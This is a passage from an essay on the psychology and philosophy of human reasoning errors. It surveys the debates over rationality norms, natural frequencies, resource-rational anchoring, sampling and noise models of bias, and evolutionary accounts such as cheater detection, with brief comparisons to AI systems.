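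His argument starts from how anyone could justify a norm. Nobody can look up the correct rules of reasoning, so philosophers and logicians begin with intuitions about particular cases and look for the simplest set of rules that fits most of them. A psychologist describing people's competence would apply the same method to the same intuitions, and so arrive at the same rules. If people had a different competence, they would have different intuitions, and the norms would have to change to match. Experiments can therefore show that people are sometimes careless or forgetful, but not that their competence is faulty.

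Stich points out that linguistic competence differs between a Korean and a Frenchman, and nobody asks which of them is correct. If competence in reasoning also varies, Cohen's method produces several norms. Cohen could say that each norm is right for the people who have it, or that the majority's is right, but either answer would make a stupid inference correct if enough people were disposed to make it. For example, an athlete who has just had the best season of her life will probably do less well in the next, since some of her success was luck. Most people overlook this, but sensible people distrust their intuition once they learn that statisticians agree on the point. Stich concludes that norms depend on the considered judgments of experts, and that ordinary reasoning can fall short of those judgments, as ordinary ideas about physics do.

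In *Without Good Reason* (1996), Edward Stein disputes the claim that the two sets of rules coincide. He argues that justifying a norm draws on philosophical arguments and scientific findings as well as intuitions about cases. For instance, the argument from sure losses supports the probability axioms whatever people's intuitions about the Linda problem are. A description of how people reason leaves out such arguments, so it can differ from the norm.

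In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), Stanovich and West tested whether carelessness explains people's reasoning errors. Students who did well on one task tended to do well on others, which would not happen if errors were mere slips, so carelessness cannot explain most of them. Abler students also tended to give the textbook answer, as did people who had heard the arguments for both answers. Stanovich and West took this as support for many of the textbook norms, though clever students may simply have learned the textbook answers. On a few problems, including some about base rates, abler students did not favour the textbook answer, and Stanovich and West allowed that the experimenters might have chosen the wrong norm there.

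Part of Cohen's idea survives. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, notes that people are much better at recognising a valid conclusion than at producing one, and suggests that they often go wrong because they start from an incomplete picture of the problem. But people do not always recognise the better argument, and most of the students who compared two arguments about Linda failed to do so. A doctor's underlying competence also does not help a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis.

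### Whether the experimenters used the right norm

Gigerenzer (1991) offered another defense of people, arguing that most of their supposed errors do not violate probability theory. One of his reasons is that statisticians have long disagreed about what a probability is. Frequentists define it as how often something happens in a class of cases, such as the death rate among fifty-year-old male pub owners in Bavaria. For a strict frequentist, the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller has no meaning, so no judgment of it can be wrong.

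Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answer that forecasters routinely give the chance of rain on a particular Sunday, and that someone who gave a 99% chance to both an event and its opposite would plainly be mistaken. Besides, the rule people break in the Linda problem is a rule of logic and doesn't need numbers. Samuels, Stich and Bishop, in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, add that if questions about the probability of a single event were meaningless, the right response would be "Huh?", and people who gave a number would still be making an error.

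The frequentist defence also excuses too much. It would excuse the AIDS counsellor who misinformed a client about positive tests, because the counsellor was talking about a single person, yet Gigerenzer himself treats the error as serious.

Gigerenzer (1996) makes a better point about language in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. Dictionary meanings of "probable" include "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth", and a feminist bank teller is arguably the more plausible character. Between 20% and 50% of participants seem to take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, and another 10% to 20% read "bank teller and feminist" as "if she is a bank teller, then she is a feminist". Gigerenzer regards working out a speaker's meaning in this way as a sign of intelligence. The conjunction rule itself can also mislead. A sensible person asked whether a patient on the verge of death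 is more likely to die within a week or within a year might say "within a week", taking "within a year" to mean the rest of the year after that week.

Misreadings like these probably explain a good part of the original 85% error rate, but not all of it. Most people still made the error with the "whether or not" wording and when they were betting, even though a bet pays out only if the statement is true, however plausible it sounds.

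Wason's task raises a similar question about norms. Pothos and Pleskac describe a proposal by the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who treat the task as choosing the cards that should reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose you suspect that a restaurant's oysters make people ill. You would ask people who ate the oysters how they feel, and ask people who are ill what they ate. You wouldn't question everyone in town who feels fine, since hardly any of them had oysters, even though one healthy oyster-eater would refute the rule. Similarly, the 3 can be a more useful card than the 7 if the rule is about a large world in which D's and 3's are rare. This explains the popular choices well, and people may be applying a method that is good for rules of that kind. But Wason asked about four particular cards, and for those the 3 is useless.

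### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer's most influential argument is about how the numbers are presented. In the mammography problem, someone who works with percentages has to multiply twice before adding and dividing, while counts of women make the multiplication unnecessary because they already reflect how rare the disease is. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) tested this with 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. The students worked through 15 problems in each of two sessions a week apart, and wrote down their working. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to within rounding and the notes showed a valid method. One student invented his own version of Bayes' rule. He drew a beam, marked off the base rate at one end, cut a piece from each part to represent the positive cases, and compared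 the pieces.

Several groups of researchers have since compared the formats, though not always on the same kind of problem:

| Problem | Correct with probabilities or percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 problems in Salzburg | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 2 |
| The Harvard problem about a rare disease | 18% | 76% |
| Linda | about 15% | 80% or more |
| Men who have had a heart attack, and men over 55 who have had one | 35% | 75% |

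The Harvard result, which looks the most impressive, comes from comparing two versions of a question that differed in more than the use of counts. In the version with counts, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby also told people that the test catches every case and that a lottery had selected the sample. The original question included neither detail. According to Samuels and colleagues, Cosmides and Tooby found that asking for the answer as a count helped the most, followed closely by giving the information as counts.

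### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

The heart attack result comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who found in 1983 that counts reduce conjunction errors and resented Gigerenzer's use of the finding against them. They thought counts help because people picture individuals and can see that one group lies inside another. If so, counts should stop helping when people see only one of the groups.

To test this, Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. When the same students estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule that feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers. When different students made the two estimates, the typical answer was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. In an earlier experiment, Kahneman and Tversky found the same error in counts. People estimated that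 four pages of text would contain nearly three times as many seven-letter words ending in "ing" as seven-letter words with "n" as the second-to-last letter, although every word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position.

Gigerenzer objects that nobody contradicted themselves, since each group gave only one of the two estimates. Kahneman and Tversky compare this objection to rejecting a drug trial because no patient took both the drug and the placebo. They are right that the result reveals a tendency to judge inconsistently, and in daily life people usually face questions one at a time.

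Asking people how many answers they got right, rather than how confident they are in each one, does not make their judgments accurate either. In a study of students' knowledge of psychology, the students got 72% of questions right. Their average confidence in single answers was 81%, nine points too high, but their average estimate of the share they had got right was 63%, nine points too low.

The two sides even disagreed about what one experiment had found. Participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients, learning each time whether they were right, and one disease was three times as common as the other. Kahneman and Tversky reported that participants then judged the diseases as if they were equally common. Gigerenzer pointed out that the experimenters themselves had concluded that people used the base rates too little but did not ignore them, which is still an error, but a smaller one.

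Gigerenzer denied claiming that counts always work and said he aimed to explain when they do. He complained that Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics explain too much. When people neglect a base rate, one can blame representativeness, and when they rely on it too heavily, one can blame anchoring. Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness can be measured by asking people to rank how well a description fits. That is a fair answer about any one experiment, but it doesn't let anyone predict which heuristic people will use.

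### Later tests of formats

Later work supports the effect of counts but suggests it is more modest. In the meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, an average of 24% of people solved problems like the mammography one when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given probabilities, so most people still failed in the easier format.

Results also vary widely. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, mention a study in which no midwife correctly solved a Down syndrome screening problem, even when the numbers were given as counts, and another in which almost 90% of highly numerate students solved a short problem about red and green apples. They suspected that the wording was partly responsible, and ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults. Their changes included replacing "12 of every 15 such women" with a phrase that said exactly which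 women these were, and introducing the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", which hints that the reader should add.

People did better with natural frequencies than with probabilities only when the wording was improved in this way, so some of the errors on these problems come from misunderstanding the text. Sirota and colleagues also note that people tend to update their beliefs much better when they learn from a series of cases than when they read a statistical summary. Results on the textbook problems may therefore understate how well people reason when they can learn from experience, but much of the information people get in modern medicine and finance comes as summaries.

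### How much the two camps disagree

Samuels and colleagues argue that most of the dispute is about rhetoric. An admirer of Kahneman and Tversky called humans "uniformly probability-blind", while Gigerenzer wrote that "we need not necessarily worry about human rationality". When they write more carefully, both sides accept that people's intuitive judgments violate the norms of rationality on many problems and satisfy them on many others. Gigerenzer has to accept that there are violations because he teaches doctors to improve their answers by converting percentages into counts, and Samuels and colleagues point out that this could not help if nothing had been wrong with the answers. Kahneman and Tversky had always said that heuristics often give good answers.

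This is persuasive about the experiments, where the two sides mostly expect the same results. They still disagree about whether a problem such as the one about engineers and lawyers has a single correct answer, whether probability applies to single events, and whether representativeness explains anything. The first two disagreements determine which answers count as errors. Researchers also still dispute why counts help. Gigerenzer, Cosmides and Tooby think that the mind evolved to handle them, while others think that any format would help if it clearly showed which group lies inside which.

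Agreement about the experiments doesn't settle how rational people are overall either, since nobody has drawn a random sample of the judgments people make in a lifetime. The forum essay *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* argues that the question makes no sense without a comparison. If walking to a door takes twenty steps, with two options at each, an agent that chose at random would get there about once in a million attempts. People look extremely rational compared with that agent, but hopeless compared with one of unlimited intelligence, which could work out cures for diseases from physics and a few research articles.

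### The human standard for a comparison with AI

Cherniak's requirement sets a minimum for machines as well as people. An AI system that never drew a useful conclusion or removed a contradiction would have no beliefs to assess, but meeting this minimum would not make a system more rational than anyone.

Cohen's distinction suggests comparing people and machines at their best, which would mean giving people time and a chance to reconsider. On some tasks this would remove most of the gap between them. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined figures for their two gambles, everyone chose the better pair, so a machine could not have done better. The machine's advantage would be that it didn't need this help, which still matters when people have to act quickly or alone.

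Gigerenzer's results affect how far a machine could outperform people. A machine that always solved the Harvard problem would beat people by 82 percentage points in the original version but by only 24 in the version with counts. Averaged across studies, its lead with counts would be much larger, because most people fail even in that format. A machine could also do better on questions that people meet one at a time, with no cue that a rule applies. A more rational agent would give the same answer in percentages as in counts, and would notice that bank tellers include feminist bank tellers without needing to see the two options together.

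## Errors from limited time and computation

People may make some errors because avoiding them would take more time and effort than it's worth. A quick method that is sometimes wrong can serve someone better than a slow one that is nearly always right, because it leaves time and effort for other things. AI systems also have limited time and computing power, so they could make errors for the same reason.

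### From "good enough" to the best use of resources

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that nobody can live up to expected utility theory, because nobody can consider every consequence of every option. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, recounts Simon's example of a chess player, who would have to consider about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations to find the best move this way. Simon called his alternative bounded rationality and suggested that people "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe a person who has to choose one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays at least $5.50 whatever happens, so the person takes it without looking at the remaining five.

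Simon left open how good an option must be to count as good enough. Perhaps people should keep thinking for as long as the likely improvement justifies the time, but working that out also takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoided this regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better in the same environment. It doesn't have to work out how long to compute, because its designer may have settled that in advance. Unlike perfect rationality, the standard is attainable by definition. Russell and Subramanian constructed provably bounded-optimal programs for one class of machines, and proposed bounded optimality as a way to characterize the whole field of AI.

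Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people and call it resource rationality. The best procedure, h*, is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of running it:

h* = argmax over h of ( E[utility of h's result] − E[cost of running h] )

Here h ranges over the procedures a human brain can carry out, and the cost is the value of what else the person could have done with the same time and attention. If another hour of reading reviews would get a shopper a kettle that is better by $3, and the shopper values the hour at $10, the resource-rational choice is to stop reading. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have already found good procedures for most situations, and that people use these rather than solving the formula in their heads. An answer from such a procedure can still be an error by the norms of probability, even though the person was right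 to use the procedure.

### Anchoring as early stopping

Lieder and three colleagues used this idea to explain anchoring, the pull of a starting number on an estimate. In their model, a person starts from the anchor and considers a small random change. If the new value is more probable, given what the person knows, the person adopts it. If it is less probable, the person adopts it only some of the time. Statisticians run the same method on computers. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but each step removes a constant share of the remaining bias, so later steps achieve less and less. The average estimate after t steps is approximately:

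Average estimate = rᵗ × anchor + (1 − rᵗ) × x

Here x is the value that the person's knowledge supports, and r is the share of the bias that survives each step.

Take the wheel of fortune and the question about African countries in the United Nations. Suppose a person's knowledge supports an answer of 25%, and each step halves the bias. From an anchor of 65, the first step removes 20 points of bias, the second 10, the third 5 and the fourth 2.5. If taking a step is as bad as being wrong by 4 more points, the person should stop after the third step, with an estimate of 30%. From an anchor of 10, the person should stop after a single step, at 17.5%. Two people who know the same things and stop at the right moment therefore give different answers because of the wheel. Cheaper steps shrink the difference:

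| Cost of a step (in points of error) | Estimate from an anchor of 65 | Estimate from an anchor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% (3 steps) | 17.5% (1 step) |
| 1 | 26.25% (5 steps) | 23.1% (3 steps) |
| 0.01 | 25.02% (11 steps) | 24.99% (10 steps) |

Lieder and colleagues defend starting from the wheel's number by arguing that in everyday life, when someone asks whether a quantity is above or below some number, the number is usually a clue. That is reasonable for ordinary conversation, but Tversky and Kahneman's participants had watched the wheel spin, so they could see that its number was random.

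The model fits several older findings. People adjust less under time pressure, when they have something else on their minds, and when they have been drinking. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, report a more direct test, in which they set the costs themselves. Participants recruited online learned a bus's timetable, saw ten examples of when it had actually left, and then predicted when a passenger who had reached the stop at a given time would depart. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. The researchers estimated from the pattern of answers that people started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes, and calculated how far they moved from there towards the right answer:

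| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 44% of the way | 58% of the way |
| Time costs points | 20% of the way | 43% of the way |

Both costs had the effect the model predicts. The analysis included only 24 people, but a second experiment, which gave people the anchors, again found that they adjusted less when time was expensive. But the results don't establish that people stopped adjusting at the best moment. Because each cost had only two levels, people might have switched between a fast and a careful way of answering. Even when time was free and errors were expensive, they adjusted little more than halfway.

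Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. If people stop early to save effort, large rewards should make them more accurate, but such rewards barely helped the students in Nairobi. Lieder and colleagues cite experiments by Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson in which payment reduced anchoring only when people knew which way to adjust. This might explain why payment often fails to reduce anchoring, but it doesn't explain why the students also did badly on Wason's cards, where they probably had enough time but didn't know the right method.

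### Deciding from very few samples

Many theories of this kind assume that people judge by sampling, which means they think of a few cases and go by those. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence for this. In one study, people were told that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and guessed its total baking time. The median guess was close to the best possible prediction from real baking times, but individual guesses varied about as much as the real times did, as if each person had thought of only one or two cakes.

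Vul and colleagues show that deciding from one or a few samples can be the best policy for someone who has many decisions to make, even though statisticians often use hundreds or thousands. Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and the probability that one of them is the better choice is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. A driver who knew the probabilities for both routes would choose correctly 75% of the time on average. A driver who imagines the traffic just once, and picks whichever route was faster in that imagined case, is right two thirds of the time. Guessing at random would be right half the time, so the first sample provides most of the possible benefit.

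Now suppose that each right choice wins $1 and each wrong one loses $1, that acting on a choice takes five seconds, and that each sample takes one second. Vul and colleagues' formulas then give these results for ten minutes of decisions:

| Samples per decision | Share right | Decisions made | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 120 | $0 |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | $33 |
| 3 | 70% | 75 | $30 |
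| 5 | 71% | 60 | $26 |

Vul and colleagues found that deciding from one sample earns the most overall when acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample, even though more samples would make each decision better. If wrong choices carry no penalty and drawing a sample takes as long as acting, guessing at random is best.

The result depends on having more decisions waiting. A patient choosing a surgeon has no others waiting and a lot to lose, so they should think for longer. People do seem to respond to the stakes. When one of two options pays off 70% of the time and the other pays off the remaining 30%, people often choose the first about 70% of the time. This makes them right only 58% of the time, while always choosing the first would make them right 70% of the time. Lieder and Griffiths note that people move closer to always choosing the better option as the payments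 grow, as expected if they draw more samples when more is at stake.

### How noise can produce bias

Sampling explains why answers scatter. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that random errors can also explain some biases. They imagine a person who follows probability theory but has an unreliable memory. To judge the probability of A, the person goes through remembered episodes, counts those that contain A and divides by the total. Each time there is a small probability, d, of misreading the episode, either by missing A or by seeing it where it was absent. The average estimate is then:

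Average estimate of P(A) = (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

Suppose d is 0.1 and A happened in 5 out of 100 episodes. On average the person recognises 4.5 of the 5 but also wrongly counts 9.5 of the other 95, so the estimate is 14% instead of 5%. For an event that happened in 95 episodes the average estimate is 86%, and for one that happened in 50 it is correct. People's estimates are often pulled towards 50% in this way. The misreadings are random, but when an event is rare there are far more chances to count it when it didn't happen than to miss it when it did, so the estimates have a predictable bias.

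Conjunction errors arise instead from random variation in the estimates. Suppose that 5 of 100 remembered women were bank tellers, and that 4 of the 5 were also feminists. With d at 0.1, the average estimates are 14% for bank tellers and 13.2% for feminist bank tellers, so the averages are in the right order. But each estimate typically varies by about 3 percentage points from one attempt to the next, and the person misreads the two counts independently. The estimate for feminist bank tellers will therefore be higher about 38% of the time. If the true figures were 50% and 20%, the averages would be 50% and 26%, and the error would almost never happen. In experiments, the error is also most common when one of the two events is unlikely and the other is likely, as with Linda.

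Costello and Watts tested their theory with a sum in which the noise should cancel out. Probability theory requires that:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

Noise distorts all four estimates, but since there are two on each side, it should shift both sides equally on average. In two experiments, people's separate estimates were biased, but the two sides were very nearly equal on average. It is hard to see why judging by resemblance would produce errors that cancel so closely. Costello and Watts also cite a study in which people made conjunction errors about imaginary aliens, for whom they had no stereotypes.

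The theory has trouble explaining the size of the effect. Since the averages are always in the right order, the error rate in this simple version cannot exceed 50%, but it was 85% for Linda. Costello and Watts answer that confusing wording inflated the original figure, and that better-controlled experiments find rates between 10% and 50%. A more serious difficulty is that the averages were in the wrong order when each of Kahneman and Tversky's students estimated only one of the two numbers for women like Linda. Random misreading cannot produce that, though Costello and Watts point to another study in which asking for counts removed such reversals. Their model also leaves out conditional probabilities, so it doesn't explain the errors about mammograms.

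### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same averages without any misreading. Someone who calls five train journeys to mind, none of them late, would be rash to conclude that trains are never late. A sensible person allows for the small sample by moving the estimate towards 50%. If the event occurs in M out of N samples, the estimate is:

Estimate = (M + β) / (N + 2β)

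Here β is larger the more strongly the person expects middling probabilities. When β is 1, the estimated probability of a late train is 1/7, or about 14%.

The average estimates in this model match Costello and Watts's exactly if d equals β/(N + 2β). For example, eight samples with β at 1 correspond to a d of 0.1. In this model, however, the pull towards the middle improves accuracy. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, it reduces the average squared error by a fifth for someone with eight samples. It also makes that person's estimates less coherent, because the estimates for several exclusive possibilities can add up to more than the estimate for the whole.

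The two theories disagree about conditional probabilities. In two experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the Bayesian sampler better predicted people's average judgments. Which theory better described the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples the researchers assumed people had drawn. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* found, unlike most earlier work, that coherence and accuracy go together. The Bayesian sampler can account for both results, because more samples make a person's estimates more coherent and more accurate, but the link can be too weak for a study to detect.

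### Risk preferences and complexity

The accounts so far concern beliefs. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) makes a similar argument about the choices that prospect theory describes. People commonly pay too much for a small chance of a gain, which prospect theory attributes to the weight they give to small probabilities. Oprea compared lotteries with "mirrors", which involve no risk. A lottery might offer a 10% chance of $25, while its mirror pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. People misvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, and those who misvalued one most tended to misvalue the other most. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

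If people overpay for lottery tickets because the calculation is hard, a machine that can multiply should not overpay, but better arithmetic would not change the choice of people who overpay because they like long shots.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025) and found that 75% of the participants had made mistakes on comprehension questions. These participants valued an option above a plainly better one 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Those who probably did understand the task valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

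Oprea replied that his critics had refuted claims he never made, since he argues only that complexity influences how people value lotteries and does not reject prospect theory as a description of their behavior. He also objected that the reanalysis relied on medians, which a small change in the data could have shifted. Simonsohn (2025) defended the medians in *“Complexity” 2*. The critics make the stronger argument about causes, because people who value $2.50 correctly but still overpay for the lottery are not struggling with the multiplication. But these people are a minority of the sample, and the confusion of the rest shows how easily a complicated question misleads people.

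### Whether a cost can excuse any error

If rationality means balancing accuracy against the burdens of thinking, a theorist can make any behaviour look rational by assuming the right burdens. Someone who ignores a doctor's warning might be avoiding worry, and someone who answers the Linda problem wrongly might be saving effort. Costello and Watts quote a similar complaint by Bowers and Davis that Bayesian theories of the mind have so many adjustable assumptions that they can fit almost any result. Lieder and Griffiths's method is open to this objection because its last step is to revise the assumed burdens and limits when the predictions fail.

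The objection is weak when researchers decide beforehand how much time, effort and errors count. In the bus experiment they set the penalty for each second and each error, and people could have failed to respond to those penalties. Lieder and Griffiths describe another case, in which a computer searched for the best way to choose between gambles when looking up each payoff takes effort. It found a shortcut that psychologists had not known about, which is to look only at what each gamble pays in the most likely outcome and take the first that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use this shortcut in the situations where it works best.

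When the penalty for using time and computation is fixed, the theory can also be used to identify where people fall short. In one study of planning, people scored about 86% of the maximum on a measure that balanced good decisions against time spent, but their individual steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. In experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they typically gather too much evidence before answering and so earn fewer rewards. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They offer the theory mainly as a way to generate precise hypotheses, and it is much more convincing in that role than as a general defence of human judgment.

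### Why faster machines would still approximate

No computer is fast enough to remove these limits. Exact reasoning with probabilities requires tracking every combination of possibilities, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as variables are added. Vul and colleagues note that there are more than 3 million possible patterns of cause and effect among six variables. Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so a method that checks every combination can handle only about ten more variables on a computer that is a thousand times faster.

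Cleverer methods can avoid checking every combination in many cases, but probably not in all. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, is "NP-hard". A method that was fast for every network could also be used to quickly solve a huge class of other problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In the hardest cases, even a good approximation can take too long to compute.

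Cooper's result concerns problems with many interdependent variables. The mammography problem has only two and takes one line of arithmetic. A well-designed machine should make no errors from lack of computing power on problems that simple. An AI system that forecasts an economy or diagnoses a patient with several interacting diseases may still have to approximate.

For those harder problems, better hardware lets a machine reach a given accuracy in less time. In the ten-minute game above, suppose a machine can draw a sample in a twentieth of a second instead of a second. Its best policy is then to draw nine samples per decision, which raises its accuracy from 67% to 73%, close to the limit of 75%. If the machine also acts twenty times faster, however, one sample is best again, so it makes more decisions but its accuracy returns to 67%. A trading program that competes to act within microseconds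 could therefore be as hasty, relative to what it could have worked out with more time, as a person with a minute to decide.

Better memory helps in a similar way, because a database almost never misreads a record. If d, the chance of misreading a record, falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the average estimate for an event with a probability of 5% falls from 14% to 5.1%. A language model does not automatically get this benefit, because it doesn't store its training text as records that it can count. Reliable parts also would not remove every error. Lieder and Griffiths cite an argument by Beck and colleagues that the noise measured in nerve cells is too small to explain how variable and inaccurate people's decisions are, so the brain's approximations must cause much of the error. A machine with no noise in its circuits would still need approximations, and these could have biases of their own.

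The number of remaining errors also depends on the program. Engineers or a training process may not find a bounded-optimal program, meaning one that performs as well as any program can on the given hardware, and a poor program on a fast computer can do worse than a good one on a slow computer. Because computation costs money, developers may also choose to answer a million questions fairly well rather than a thousand as well as the hardware allows.

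## Errors from past environments and unequal costs

Any mind with limited time and computation will make errors, but evolution gave humans two further sources of error. Human habits of thought developed in conditions that have mostly disappeared, so some of them may go wrong today. Natural selection also rewards survival and reproduction rather than accuracy, so it can favour a habit that is usually wrong if its mistakes do little harm.

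### Mismatch

Selection removes an error only if the error leaves animals with fewer offspring and they meet the situation often, over many generations. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) describes a male bird that took its reflection in a car's bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Attacking rivals works well where everything that looks like a rival is a real bird, but it fails around shiny bumpers, a kind of failure biologists call mismatch. If shiny bumpers had been around for long enough, males that ignored them would have left more offspring.

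People may also make errors because their minds evolved in a different environment. The psychologist Leda Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, points out that the genus *Homo* is about two million years old and agriculture only about 10,000, too short a time for much evolution. She therefore expects human minds to suit the life of hunter-gatherers, who had no percentages, insurance policies or cards with letters on them. Gigerenzer's view that the mind evolved to handle counts is a similar explanation.

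Mismatch doesn't explain every error well. People have presumably been estimating how long jobs will take for as long as they have made plans, yet their plans still overrun. The idea is also hard to test because nobody can observe ancestral humans. The best evidence would be a confirmed prediction about modern people that follows from ancestral conditions and that nobody would otherwise expect, and Cosmides set out to find one.

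### Reasoning about cheats

Cosmides started from the premise that trading favours can evolve only if those who cooperate can spot cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it. She predicted that people have mental rules specialised for finding cheats, and that these would show up in Wason's card task. The usual explanation at the time for people's success with the drinking-age rule was that they remember cases of under-age drinking. To exclude memory as an explanation, she invented rules that no participant could have encountered before.

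One rule allowed only men with a facial tattoo to eat cassava root. In one story, cassava was a prized aphrodisiac, and a man needed the tattoo before he could eat it. In another, tattooed men merely lived in a different place from the others, and perhaps ate whatever was available there. Cosmides also reversed some of the contracts, for example to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logically, the cards to check are then the tattooed man and the man eating something else. Someone looking for cheats would still check the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava. Each experiment had 24 Harvard students, and the rule was either a law or a private deal:

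| Rule | Cards counted | Law | Private deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar contract | Possible cheats (also the logical answer) | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar contract, reversed | Possible cheats (not the logical answer) | 67% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar description | Logical answer | 21% | 25% |
| Familiar description, about transport | Logical answer | 46% | 38% |

Only one of the 48 students who saw a reversed contract gave the logical answer. If Cosmides is right, a mental rule that protects people in ordinary dealings can make them break a norm of logic.

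Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, offer a simpler explanation for the reversed contracts. Someone who hears "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10" naturally assumes they won't get the $10 unless they hand over the watch. If the students understood the deal this way, their answers were sensible, and no special mechanism is needed to explain them.

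### Permissions, intentions and relevance

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak thought that people have a more general rule for permissions. Whenever an action is allowed only on some condition, people check those who have acted and those who have not met the condition. In one of their experiments, 61% solved a problem about an unspecified "action A" with a "precondition P", compared with 19% for a problem about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the permission problem restated its rule in other words, while the letters-and-numbers problem did not.

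Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, tested the two theories against each other with three versions of a tribal law about who must tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. All three versions were permissions, but only the one for people going out at night permitted something people would enjoy. With that version, 80% of students found the right cards, compared with 52% when the law applied to people staying at home and 44% when it applied to people taking out the garbage.

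When the story said that taking out the garbage was dangerous and that the rock gave protection, 72% succeeded. Cosmides and her colleagues attribute this to a second specialised mechanism, for reasoning about precautions, and cite evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange while sparing reasoning about precautions. But even the students given the dullest permissions did much better than people usually do with letters and numbers, so a general understanding of permissions may partly explain the results.

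Another of their experiments is harder for the rival theories. Students had to check whether four volunteers had followed a rule that only children living in Dover City could go to its excellent high school. The rule was always the same, but the volunteers differed:

- **Possible cheats.** Mothers had processed their own children's papers. 68% of students chose the right cards.
- **Possible saboteurs.** Volunteers who were angry with their boss wanted to cause chaos. 45% were right.
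- **Possible mistakes.** Helpful elderly ladies had become absent-minded. 27% were right.

In every version, a broken rule would give a child a place that the family had not paid for. If people had only learned to protect themselves against losses, they should have done equally well each time. Cosmides and her colleagues had predicted the difference, because avoiding cheats in future depends on knowing who cheats on purpose. In a follow-up, they varied whether the volunteers could benefit from breaking the rule, meant to break it and could easily do so. The success rate was 64% with all three cues, 46% with two, and 26% with one or none.

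Sperber and Girotto doubt that the task measures reasoning at all. They think people pick whichever cards seem relevant once they have understood the text, and that the right cards stand out if the exception to the rule is easy to picture and would matter in the story. One of their examples has two versions, and nobody can cheat in either. When a prince boasted that everyone of working age in his country has a job, 70% of participants chose correctly, presumably because the exception, an unemployed person, is familiar. When he remarked instead that people over 65 are without a job, only 25% did.

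Changing the story can also make people do much worse on a permission rule. When people were asked to check a rule that travellers to East Africa must be immunised against cholera, 62% chose the right cards. When the story added that the rule was no longer in force, 15% did, and most people looked instead for travellers who had been immunised unnecessarily.

The relevance theory explains more cases than Cosmides's does, though it explains the Dover City results less easily. One could argue that dishonest mothers make a broken rule seem more relevant than forgetful old ladies do, but that explanation relies on already knowing the results.

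A specialised mechanism should also work without much effort. In *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013) gave 281 students a contract or a description adapted from Cosmides, and asked some of them to remember a pattern of dots while they chose their cards. As predicted, the extra task made students worse at the description but not at the contract. Relevance could still explain this result, because the students read the story before they saw the dots and may already have grasped which cases mattered.

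The improvement is well established. Researchers have found it in children of three or four, and among the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon as well as in industrial countries. The evidence that people inherit a mechanism for it is much weaker. Cosmides acknowledged that her original experiments did not test where the ability comes from. People could learn it, since children everywhere grow up among people who trade and complain about cheats.

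### False alarms and misses

Error management theory concerns habits that may still work even though they produce many mistakes, whereas mismatch concerns habits that used to work. Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed the theory in 2000, and Haselton and Daniel Nettle developed it in 2006. The reasoning is like that behind a sensitive smoke alarm, which people put up with because a false alarm over burnt toast is a nuisance but a missed fire can kill them.

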